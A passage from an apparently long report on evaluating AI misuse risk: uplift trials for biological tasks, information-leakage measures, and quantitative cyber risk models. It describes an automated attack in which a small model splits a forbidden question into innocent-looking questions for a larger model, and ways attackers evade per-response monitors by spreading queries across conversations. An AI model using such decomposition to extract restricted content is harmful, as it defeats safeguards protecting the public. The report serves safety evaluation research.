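After a second attempt, four of five in the model group had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three of five for the control group, but the successes they describe add up to two. A specialist helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced any difference between the groups. The researchers treat the trial as a pilot and give more weight to their observations of how people used the model than to the number of successes.

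Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, and researchers can't measure whether a model helps with a task that nearly everyone can finish.

### Why the written and laboratory results disagree

Better models do not explain the gap between Zhang's large gains and Hong's small ones, because participants in both trials used models from mid-2025, several of them the same. The control groups in both trials also had internet access.

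Part of the explanation is that a novice who copies a model's written answer may score well without understanding it or the question. Zhang and colleagues found that responses from people with models often contained text that the models had written. In a laboratory, someone has to turn the text into movements and notice when the result looks wrong. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because videos show the movements rather than describing them in text.

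The trials also suggest that practical skill is not the whole barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The model group had more trouble with DNA assembly, where they needed correct facts. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

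Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Benchmarks hide this problem, because specialists write the questions in technical language and the model answers them directly. If Hong and colleagues are right, experts could gain more than novices from the same models in laboratory work because, as explained earlier, they understand more of each response. None of the three laboratory trials included experts, so this remains untested.

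The outcomes also differ in whether partial success counts. On a written test, each additional correct answer raises the average. Hong's main outcome required success in every core task, so a model that helps with most steps can leave it unchanged if one difficult step still stops nearly everyone. This fits the finding that the model group led on 21 of 22 steps but not in the final count.

Even the laboratory trials leave out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, and their participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate expected harm from the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from each success, but concluded that the evidence on biological risks was too thin to support a numerical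 threshold.

### Experts with newer models

The more recent expert trials come mainly from Anthropic, and all of them use written work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, describes a trial in which 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Independent graders did not judge any plan to be both highly creative and likely to succeed, and Opus 4.6 gave no significant improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

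In another trial for the same system card, experts wrote a detailed virology protocol, and the groups with the model made significantly fewer critical errors than the control group. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, also included a virology protocol trial. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that card, participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, and nobody produced a complete protocol. These figures compare one model with another, so they do not measure uplift over the internet. Participants also did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that differences of about one error may be noise.

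Anthropic has since taken a firmer view of what well-equipped people could gain. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

These trials don't show that experts gain less than novices. The experts' scores doubled and Zhang's novices became three and a half times as accurate, but the participants had different tasks, models, time limits and graders. Even if all of these had matched, the two ratios could not be compared directly.

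### Ratios and low baselines

A ratio divides by the control group's score, so the same improvement looks larger when that score is lower. Three results for novices from Zhang and colleagues show this.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Handling human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
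| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |

The models improved scores on virology troubleshooting by the largest ratio but the fewest points. They added nearly three times as many points on the coding task.

The same arithmetic limits what an expert trial can find. With a perfect model, a novice who starts at 5.1 per cent could improve their score almost twentyfold. An expert who starts at 22.2 per cent, the experts' score on the virology test, could multiply theirs by at most 4.5, and someone who starts at 90 per cent could improve theirs by only about 11 per cent. Comparing ratios therefore favours novices, because their lower starting scores leave room for larger ratios.

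Odds ratios do not have this ceiling, but they can mislead because the same odds ratio can describe very different gains. An odds ratio multiplies a group's odds of success, just as k, the strength of a hint, multiplied a reader's odds in the previous section. Suppose that models multiplied everyone's odds by 4.16, Zhang's overall figure. A novice who started at 5 per cent would reach 18 per cent, a gain of 13 points. An expert who started at 22.2 per cent would reach 54 per cent, a gain of 32 points. Their odds ratios would be equal, but the novice would gain more as a ratio of scores (3.6 times against 2.4), and the expert would gain more than twice as many points.

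The difference in scores is usually the better guide to harm, as it was for the ten-step project in the previous section, but it can understate improvements near the top of the scale. The same odds ratio raises an expert's score from 90 to 97 per cent. That is only seven points, but it removes about three quarters of the remaining failures, and the effect adds up over ten steps. A trial should therefore publish both groups' scores so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

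Low baselines also make ratios unstable. In Hong's trial, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them. If two more of the 77 people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the models would have appeared to help rather than hinder. The tripling in the Los Alamos pilot likewise depends on two people.

We can roughly convert these scores into leakage by treating each group's share of correct answers as its average belief in the correct answer. On virology troubleshooting, the move from 0.051 to 0.277 gives 0.277 × log2(0.277/0.051), or about 0.68 bits. The human pathogen test gives about 0.82 bits. Leakage ranks these two tests in the same order as the difference in scores does, because it weights the log ratio by the final belief.

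These figures probably understate the average leakage to individual novices, and a group average can hide a few people who learned a great deal. The log-sum inequality guarantees that applying the formula to averages never gives more than the average of the individual values. Suppose two people both start with a belief of 0.051, and one learns nothing while the other reaches 0.503. Their average final belief is 0.277, as in the trial, but the leakage is zero for the first person and about 1.66 bits for the second, an average of 0.83 bits.

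### Why so few trials compare novices and experts directly

A fair comparison needs four groups who attempt the same task: novices with the model, novices without it, experts with it and experts without it. OpenAI's 2024 study had all four, but the experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, which made the comparison unfair. As a security precaution, OpenAI gave the version without refusals only to vetted experts, who worked under supervision at a secure site.

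A trial with four groups also needs many more participants. Suppose scores have the same variance, σ², in every group of a trial with N participants. With two equal groups, the estimate of uplift has a variance of 4σ²/N. With four equal groups, the estimate of the difference between the experts' uplift and the novices' uplift has a variance of 16σ²/N. Measuring that difference as precisely as a simple trial measures one uplift would therefore take four times as many participants. In OpenAI's study, the experts' accuracy gain of 0.88 points was not significant. The gap between their gain and the students' gain was smaller, at 0.63 points, so the evidence that experts gained more than students is weaker than the evidence that experts gained at all.

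Recruiting those people is expensive, and every repetition of a study exposes a new group to information about biological threats, which is partly why OpenAI kept its study to 100 participants. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of July 2025 lists a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, which had published its study a year and a half earlier. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a newer Anthropic model, urges even Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants.

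Developers have also tended to ask separate questions about the two groups, because their safety policies treat helping people with basic training and helping advanced teams as different dangers. Anthropic asked its earlier participants to plan how to acquire a weapon and its PhD biologists to invent new workflows. Each task suits its group, but the two scores are not on a common scale.

It is difficult to find one task that suits both novices and experts. Experts may not need the model for a task that novices can finish, which leaves no room for uplift, while nearly all novices may fail a task that challenges experts, with or without help, as happened to Hong's participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Researchers could then give both groups the same procedure and compare their gains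 on the segments where neither group almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

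## How does the prior change as answers accumulate?

When a novice asks a model several questions, their belief after each response becomes their prior for the next. A tester who measures every response against the novice's original prior can therefore find almost no leakage in a conversation that has revealed the answer.

In Clarkson and colleagues' account of an attacker who runs a program repeatedly, the posterior from one run typically becomes the prior for the next. Glukhov and colleagues built an automated attack that works similarly. A small language model breaks a forbidden question into three innocent-looking ones, puts them to a larger model and saves the relevant parts of the replies. It then reads its notes, so it is better informed when it writes three more questions. Finally, it answers the forbidden question from everything it has collected.

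### Five hints

Suppose an attacker gives the correct answer a prior of 0.01 and then receives five partial hints, each four times as likely if that answer is correct as if it is wrong (a k of 4). The hints are independent, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, seeing one hint doesn't change how likely the others are. Each hint therefore multiplies the attacker's odds by 4, and the five together move them from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour.

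| Hint | Belief before | Belief after | Log ratio (bits) | Leakage from the updated prior (bits) | Leakage to a fresh novice (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 1.50 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Sum of unrounded figures | | | 6.51 | 1.86 | 0.38 |
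| Start to finish | 0.01 | 0.91 | 6.51 | 5.94 | |

On this one question, the attacker ends up about as sure as the expert in the earlier examples, who started at 0.90. A tester who uses a fresh novice each time would report 0.08 bits for every hint, so all five hints would pass under the invented limit of 0.5 bits from the first section.

A tester who follows the same attacker throughout would fail the third and fourth hints, because by then the attacker's prior is near 0.27, where a hint of this strength leaks the most. But even this tester's figures add up to only 1.86 bits, while the leakage from start to finish is 5.94 bits.

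### Why the leakages do not add up

Plain log ratios do add up. The first two hints contribute log2(0.04/0.01) and log2(0.14/0.04), and the middle belief of 0.04 cancels, leaving log2(0.14/0.01). Clarkson and colleagues prove that their unweighted measure adds up this way over any series of runs. In their password example, the program's rejection of the first guess gave the attacker 5.64 bits. If it also rejects a second guess, the attacker gains 1 more bit and knows the password. The total of 6.64 bits equals the gain from a single jump in belief from 0.01 to 1.

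The weighted measure does not add up in this way, because the weight changes as the attacker's belief grows. The first hint has a log ratio of 1.96 bits and a weight of 0.04, which makes it worth about 0.08 bits. Calculating over all five hints at once gives the same 1.96 bits a weight of 0.91, which makes the first hint worth 1.78 bits. The lower figure is right for an attacker who stops after one hint, and the higher one for an attacker who collects all five.

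An attacker can exploit this difference by obtaining the evidence in small pieces. One response with a k of 1,024 would carry the same evidence as the five hints and leak the full 5.94 bits. As the pieces get smaller, the sum of their leakages falls towards (0.91 − 0.01)/ln 2, or about 1.30 bits, although the attacker's final belief is the same. Adding up leakage response by response therefore underestimates the total most for patient attackers.

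### When the hints are not independent

Five paraphrases of one hint contain no more evidence than the hint, so an attacker who recognises the repetition stays at 0.04. But dependence between responses can also increase what they reveal together. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) gives an example in which the secret is 0 or 1 with equal odds. A program prints the result of a coin toss, also 0 or 1, and then whether the toss matches the secret. Neither output alone gives any information about the secret, but together they reveal it completely.

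Kawamoto and colleagues also show that, under some measures, adding up the leakage from each output can understate the total, even when the outputs are independent. They measure leakage by the chance that the attacker's best guess is right. In their example, the attacker is already 90 per cent sure of the secret and consults a source whose reports are right 90 per cent of the time. A single contrary report only makes the two possibilities equally likely, so it doesn't improve the attacker's guess and the leakage is zero. Two contrary reports do change the guess. With two reports, the attacker's chance of being right rises to 97.2 per cent, a leakage of 0.11 bits.

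### Human attackers and their notes

For an attacker who follows Bayes' rule, the current belief contains everything useful from the earlier hints. People seem less willing to rely on theirs. In *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate which of two bags a set of coloured balls had come from. Participants then chose whether to see their own earlier estimate or the original draws in later rounds, when they would be shown another ball. Sixty-eight per cent wanted the draws. Most of that group would have accepted a correctly calculated estimate instead, so they distrusted their own judgement.

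An attacker who has saved a conversation can go back to the evidence in the same way, and may reach a different belief without another answer from the model. A tester working with human participants should therefore let them keep the transcript and ask for their belief at the end, rather than calculate it from their earlier estimates.

### Expected leakage depends on whose probabilities we use

So far, every hint has pointed to the correct answer, but a real model's hints would sometimes be misleading. Suppose each hint is whether the model makes the remark from the earlier example, which it does 80 per cent of the time if the answer is correct and 20 per cent if it is wrong. The remark's absence is then as strong evidence against the answer as its presence is for it. After five questions, the attacker may have seen the remark anywhere from zero to five times.

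| Remarks seen | Final belief | Leakage (bits) | Chance if the answer is correct | Chance by the attacker's own prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 5.94 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 2.08 | 41% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 20% | 5.3% |
| 2 or fewer | below 0.003 | just below 0 | 6% | 93% |

The expected leakage is a weighted average of the leakage column, and the two columns of probabilities give very different results when used as weights. The attacker thinks this answer is almost certainly wrong, and so expects to see few remarks. The expected leakage is only 0.046 bits under the attacker's own probabilities.

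Better questions could not raise that average much. If an attacker follows Bayes' rule, their posterior, averaged over the responses they expect, must equal their prior. Someone who starts at 0.01 can therefore expect to become certain of this answer at most one time in a hundred. The leakage in that case would be log2(100), or 6.64 bits, so the expected leakage cannot exceed 0.066 bits. Even ordinary mutual information, which also includes growing confidence that the answer is wrong, cannot exceed about 0.08 bits.

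If the answer is correct, leakage averages 2.81 bits, about 60 times what the attacker expects. It reaches 5.94 bits in a third of these conversations.

The attacker's average helps an attacker decide whether to ask about one unlikely candidate. A provider can learn little from it about whether the truth will leak, because the candidate is false in most of the cases being averaged. With 100 equally likely candidates, the limits of 0.066 bits per candidate add up to 6.64 bits, enough to identify the right one. A provider that knows the correct answer should average over the responses its model would actually give.

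### What the composition theorem covers

Glukhov and colleagues give a theorem that converts a limit on the leakage of single responses into a limit for several responses together. Suppose a defence keeps the expected leakage of any one response at or below ε for every attacker in the prior set Φ. The expected leakage from k responses is then at most kε, plus a term for how much the responses depend on one another once the answer is fixed. This term is zero for independent responses. The theorem is meant for attackers who ask each question in a separate conversation, where the defence cannot take earlier replies into account.

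The proof assumes that the attacker's beliefs and the model's responses share one joint probability distribution, in which the average posterior equals the prior. This holds when the average is taken using the attacker's own probabilities. Under those probabilities, one hint leaks 0.012 bits on average, which gives a limit of 0.058 bits for five hints. The actual figure for five is 0.046 bits, which is within the limit.

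If we average only over cases where the answer is correct, the average posterior is 0.47 instead of 0.01. This violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem does not cover the five-hint example in the form that matters to a provider. The leakage also exceeds the theorem's limit. One hint leaks an average of 0.060 bits to a fresh novice, so the limit for five hints would be 0.30 bits, but the actual average is 2.81 bits. Putting every possible prior into Φ would raise the limit only to about 2.6 bits.

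The proof also has a gap that affects the attacker's own average. Its last step sums terms over all the answers, but leakage counts only the correct ones. In a small example that breaks the limit, an attacker gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and each of two wrong answers 0.495. The model would reply yes to two questions if the first wrong answer were true, no to both if the second were true, and at random to each if the correct answer is true.

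Either reply alone leaves the attacker's belief in the correct answer at 0.01, so each leaks nothing. One yes and one no can occur together only if the correct answer is true, so seeing both makes the attacker certain of it. The pair's expected leakage is about 0.028 bits. This exceeds the theorem's limit, which can be made as close to zero as we like, even though the replies are independent once the answer is fixed. The limit does hold for ordinary mutual information, which counts every answer.

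Language models may not meet the assumption about averages. When a Bayesian learner averages its updated beliefs over its own predictions of the next piece of data, the result should equal its current beliefs. This is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports violations of it in three experiments with language models. Newer models may behave differently, but a tester who uses a language model as the attacker should check whether the property holds before relying on a theorem about Bayesian attackers.

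### Leakage from one particular conversation

Computer security researchers distinguish between what a system leaks on average and what it leaked in a particular run. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, explain that an average over all possible outputs helps to decide whether to run a system at all. A monitor deciding whether to let a run continue needs the leakage from the output observed in that run.

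The usual formula measures leakage as the fall in uncertainty, which can miss a leak from a single output, as it did in the password example. In their own example, an attacker gives the secret 00 a probability of 7/8, and 10 and 11 a probability of 1/16 each. When the program's output rules out 00, the formula gives a leakage of −0.33 bits, even though the attacker has learned that the first digit is 1.

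Soares and colleagues trace the error to the formula's use of the attacker's prior both to determine what the attacker guesses and to judge how good that guess was. They instead judge the old and new beliefs against the best-informed belief available, which here is the posterior, and find a leakage of 3 bits. When the attacker's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the secret, this method always gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p' log2(p'/p) over all possible answers. The leakage that Glukhov and colleagues define is the term in that sum for the correct answer.

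When all five hints in a conversation point toward the right answer, the full sum is 5.63 bits, assuming the hints do not distinguish among the wrong answers. That is close to the leakage of 5.94 bits and more than a hundred times the 0.046 bits the attacker expected.

### Measuring with and without the history

A provider that can see the whole conversation should fix the attacker's prior at the first message and compare it with the attacker's belief after the latest response. Glukhov and colleagues do this in their experiments, where attacks typically consist of six questions. Measured this way, the total leakage after each of the five hints is 0.08, 0.53, 2.08, 4.45 and 5.94 bits. A monitor with a limit of 0.5 bits would withhold the second hint, while the attacker's belief is still only 0.04.

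The provider often has no such record. The attacker can start a new conversation, open another account or get the first two hints from a different company's model. The request for the third hint then looks like a beginner's first question.

In that case, Φ should include attackers who have already made some progress, with priors such as 0.04, 0.14, 0.39 and 0.72 as well as 0.01. The largest leakage from one hint is then 0.63 bits instead of 0.08, so a limit of 0.5 bits would block the hint. Real beginners would lose it too, although it would have told them very little. The figure still describes only the next response. Five responses at 0.63 bits come to about 3.2 bits, well short of the 5.94 bits that the attacker gains from start to finish.

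## Should an average over plausible attackers be reported?

An average over attackers is worth reporting, but only alongside its weights and the leakage to each group. In the example below, changing the weights alone changes the average fourfold. When researchers have estimated such weights for real attacks, their experts disagreed widely.

Average leakage is a weighted average of the leakage to each type of attacker, with the weights stated. The average in the previous section covered only the responses that one attacker might receive.

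### The case for averaging

When a provider decides whether its model should answer a question, it makes one decision for everyone who might ask. The expected harm from that decision is a sum over types of attacker, each weighted by how many there are, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed thresholds for misuse on expected harm, partly because it puts different companies' thresholds on the same scale.

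The maximum leakage doesn't reflect how many attackers learn something from a response. Suppose one response leaks 4.04 bits to one attacker in 10,000 and nothing to the rest, while another leaks 1.83 bits to all of them. The first response is worse by maximum leakage, but its average leakage is only 0.0004 bits, compared with 1.83 for the second. Blocking the first would deny many ordinary users an answer while stopping almost no attackers. The ranking by average might change if the rare attacker could do thousands of times as much damage as the others, in which case the average should weight attackers by the damage they could do.

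### Three attackers and two sets of weights

This example reuses the earlier question with four options and a stated answer that leaves every reader at 0.95. It adds a partly trained attacker, who starts at 0.60, to the novice and the expert. The weights are invented.

| Attacker | Prior | Leakage (bits) | Weight by headcount | Weight by headcount and ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25 | 1.83 | 90% | 10% |
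| Partly trained | 0.60 | 0.63 | 9% | 30% |
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.07 | 1% | 60% |
| Average leakage (bits) | | | 1.70 | 0.42 |

The first average is 0.90 × 1.83 + 0.09 × 0.63 + 0.01 × 0.07, or about 1.70 bits. The second set of weights also reflects each attacker's ability to carry out an attack. Suppose a novice has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding, a partly trained attacker 3 per cent and an expert 54 per cent. Out of 100,000 attackers, 90 novices, 270 partly trained attackers and 540 experts would succeed, which gives weights of 10, 30 and 60 per cent.

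Under the invented limit of 0.5 bits from the first section, the response fails with the first weights and passes with the second. Both averages are correct. The first is the expected leakage for an attacker picked at random, and the second is the expected leakage for one picked at random from those who would succeed.

Average leakage also differs from the leakage to an average attacker. With the headcount weights, the mean prior is 0.288, and an attacker who moved from that prior to 0.95 would gain about 1.64 bits, slightly less than the average leakage of 1.70. With the other weights, the mean prior is 0.745, and the gap is proportionally larger: the attacker would gain 0.33 bits, compared with an average leakage of 0.42.

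When all attackers finish at the same belief, their average leakage is never smaller than the leakage for an attacker with the average prior. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because leakage is then a convex function of the prior, and a fall in the prior adds more leakage than an equal rise removes. For example, lowering a prior from 0.50 to 0.25 adds 0.95 bits, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.75 removes only 0.56.

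Partial hints can reverse the result. Suppose half the attackers start with a prior of 0.001 and half with 0.54, and all see a hint with a k of 4. The first group gains 0.008 bits and the second 0.50, an average of 0.26. A single attacker at the mean prior of about 0.27 would gain 0.68 bits, because a hint of this strength leaks most at that prior. The log-sum inequality from the section on trials still holds, but it applies to the group's average final belief, which is 0.41, and this single attacker would reach 0.60. Testing one typical attacker instead of a varied population can therefore overestimate or underestimate the average.

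### How risk models average over attackers

Average leakage does not measure harm, even when it is weighted by attackers' ability. In the earlier ten-step project, the expert gained fewer bits than the novice, but the expert's chance of success rose far more. Researchers who build quantitative risk models avoid this problem by estimating harm directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure.

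The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations for cyber attacks. They keep a small number that past incidents make plausible and in which AI seems likely to help, and add a few that are more novel for variety.

The second step is to break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

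An attack's chance of success is the product of its chances at each stage, where each chance assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. In an invented example, 50 attackers each make four attempts a year. An attack has three stages, with chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, so one attempt in 20 succeeds. If each of the ten successful attacks a year does $200,000 of harm, the expected harm is $2 million a year.

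The third step is to set all these figures for a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues draw on incident reports and past attack rates, and ask specialists to review the results. To test the review, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

In the fourth and fifth steps, the researchers estimate how AI changes each factor. They choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI models, and pick about five of its tasks in order of difficulty. They ask experts to estimate the factor if attackers had a model that could do a particular task but nothing harder. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and answer again. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

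Suppose the experts in the invented example expect 60 attackers, five attempts each, stage chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.32, and damage of $220,000 per successful attack. That gives 24 successful attacks a year and $5.28 million of harm. The overall chance of success has grown by 60 per cent and the other factors by 25 per cent or less, but the harm is 2.64 times as large because the increases multiply.

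The sixth step uses Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty into the estimate of expected annual harm. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a range of estimates.

In such a model, attackers' prior knowledge affects their baseline chance of success at each stage. The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage determine how much each type of attacker contributes to the total.

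### Nine kinds of cyber attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails, through ransomware gangs, to states engaged in espionage. It uses two benchmarks, Cybench, which consists of hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which consists of real software vulnerabilities. It assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities.

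With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for the amateurs, but the increase did not vary consistently with the attacker's skill. With an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks, estimated harm was higher still. By July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, the top score on Cybench had reached about 93 per cent, so the October 2025 estimates are out of date.

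Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. These estimates came from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists. The simulated experts expected current AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the best guess stays the same. The estimation method may therefore partly explain both the falls and the lack of a pattern by skill.

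Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Their estimates could be compared with the simulated experts' estimates of the same factors.

The simulated estimates of the chances of success were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 per cent. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied, so halving each of three factors makes the result one eighth as large. The human experts therefore estimated a much greater increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as great.

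The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about chances of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The disagreement is still a problem for averaging, because the quantities act as the weights. The experts agreed more closely on how much AI helps with one stage of an attack than on how many people would attack and how much damage each success would cause.

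Neither group's estimates can be checked against a known true value. One human expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline value, apparently ignoring the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI. Their estimates also varied less than the humans' did, perhaps because the simulated experts were too alike.

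In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe checking simulated experts against real outcomes as a key unsolved problem. Groups of human experts also disagree with each other, so a match with one group is weak evidence of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using language models to estimate the danger of language models is circular. Several people who developed the method, including Murray, helped write this criticism.

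### Guessed weights

The most obvious objection to an average is that nobody has counted the attackers. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that criminals reveal little about their organisations or failed attempts, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The lack of recent biological weapons attacks puts an upper limit on how common they are, but it is little evidence of who might attempt one with a model's help.

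A provider can partly answer this objection by publishing the weight it gives each group of attackers along with the leakage to that group, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the average. Sometimes a rough estimate of the weights is enough. In the three-attacker example, the average is above 0.5 bits whenever novices get at least a quarter of the total weight, however the rest is divided, so critics who accept that minimum do not need to agree on the novices' exact share.

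The cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues allows a similar check. They divide attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled criminals to states, and estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm. About 73 per cent of this comes from the two lowest tiers, mainly through phishing and common malware. However, they describe that share as a modelling choice. They set the baseline figures for ten kinds of attack to add up to a worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year, which is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

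They also left out any help that AI gives to defenders, which they think is most advanced against these common attacks. But removing the two lowest tiers still leaves about $18 billion, far above their rough reference point of $1 billion, which is taken from a California law about single catastrophic incidents. Their conclusion about public access therefore does not depend on how much weight the lowest tiers receive. Their conclusion about access limited to trusted customers has much weaker support, because it depends on untested assumptions about how well the restrictions work.

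### Attackers who respond to the model

Weights that describe today's mix of attackers may be wrong once a model is available. An expert who is already 90 per cent sure of an answer has little reason to ask for it, so the people who ask probably have more to learn than attackers in general. A helpful model may also attract people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack.

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and leaves the other attackers' chances unchanged. Out of 100,000 attackers, 450 novices would now succeed instead of 90. With weights by ability, the novices' weight would rise from 10 to about 36 per cent, and the average leakage from 0.42 to 0.82 bits. If their success encouraged more novices to try, the average would rise further.

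The risk-modelling method captures only part of this response. Experts can raise their estimate of the number of attackers when AI improves, but the method does not link that number to the attackers' chance of success. Murray and colleagues recognise that more people would probably try as their chance of success improved.

Ignoring such a link can make the average too low. Suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 100 or 300, each attacker makes one attempt, and each attempt's chance of success is equally likely to be 2 or 6 per cent. If the number of attackers and the chance of success are independent, the expected number of successes is 8. If the chance is always 6 per cent when there are 300 attackers and 2 per cent when there are 100, the expected number is 10.

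A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that could be linked in this way. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence without good reason, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating every link would fix this but require many more guesses.

Jackson and colleagues also object that most risk models are snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence. Real attackers and defenders react to each other, sometimes within hours. Modellers can include these reactions, which means estimating more factors, or keep the models simple and update them often. Workshop participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

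A provider can reduce the problem by choosing weights for the attackers it expects after release and revising them as evidence arrives. This works less well against someone who deliberately looks for methods that were given little or no weight, which is a central argument for reporting a maximum instead.

### Groups that an average hides

When the average is weighted by ability, the stated answer's score of 0.42 bits is under the 0.5-bit limit, even though the novice gains 1.83 bits, more than three times the limit. Weighting by headcount can instead hide a small group. A type of attacker who gained 4.04 bits but made up 1 per cent of the total would add only 0.04 bits to the average.

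A total in dollars can do the same. Most of the harm in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues comes from many low-value crimes, none close to a catastrophe. If better email filters halved those losses while AI doubled the losses from skilled intruders, the total would fall.

Rare disasters are particularly easy to miss. Murray and colleagues collect ranges that describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so these ranges probably understate the risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage. The researchers recommend modelling these extremes separately. In the cyber study, they add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

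Risk models can also leave out whole groups of attackers, because nobody can model every scenario. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can still help compare two defences, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

If the report lists every scenario separately, readers can at least see which groups it covers and which of them the average hides. Weighting by harm as well as headcount helps to show which groups matter most. In the ten-step project, the AI model's answers raised a novice's chance of success by about 0.6 percentage points and an expert's by 25. If there are 90 novices for each expert and everyone tries once, the novices add 0.54 successes and the expert adds 0.25. The novices add more whenever they outnumber experts by more than about 41 to one.

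That comparison assumes that every success does equal damage. If an expert's success does ten times as much damage as a novice's, the expert's contribution equals 2.5 novice successes, and experts are the greater danger. The average leakage by headcount is about 0.75 bits per step under either assumption, nearly all of it from the novices.

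## Should the worst case be reported?

The worst case is worth reporting as long as the provider also states which attackers it covers. A maximum over every conceivable attacker is close to useless because, depending on how the provider calculates it, it can be infinite for any model that answers the question or so low that every model passes. A maximum over a stated set of attackers is a real guarantee, but meeting it may make the model much less useful to harmless users.

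A measure of leakage can take the worst case over what attackers believe, what they want to find out, or how the model responds. It can also take the maximum over one of these and the average over another. Worst-case leakage is the largest leakage to any attacker in the prior set, so it is a maximum over beliefs. The guarantee that Glukhov and colleagues define uses this maximum, but it assumes the attacker wants the answer to one fixed forbidden question, and it averages over the model's possible responses.

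### A limit that needs no weights

A maximum over attackers, unlike an average, doesn't depend on weights that nobody can measure well. If no attacker in the prior set can gain more than 0.5 bits, no weighted average over that set can exceed 0.5 bits either. The limit therefore holds for any mix of these attackers, even if a new model attracts a different one, and critics who disagree about the weights can still accept it.

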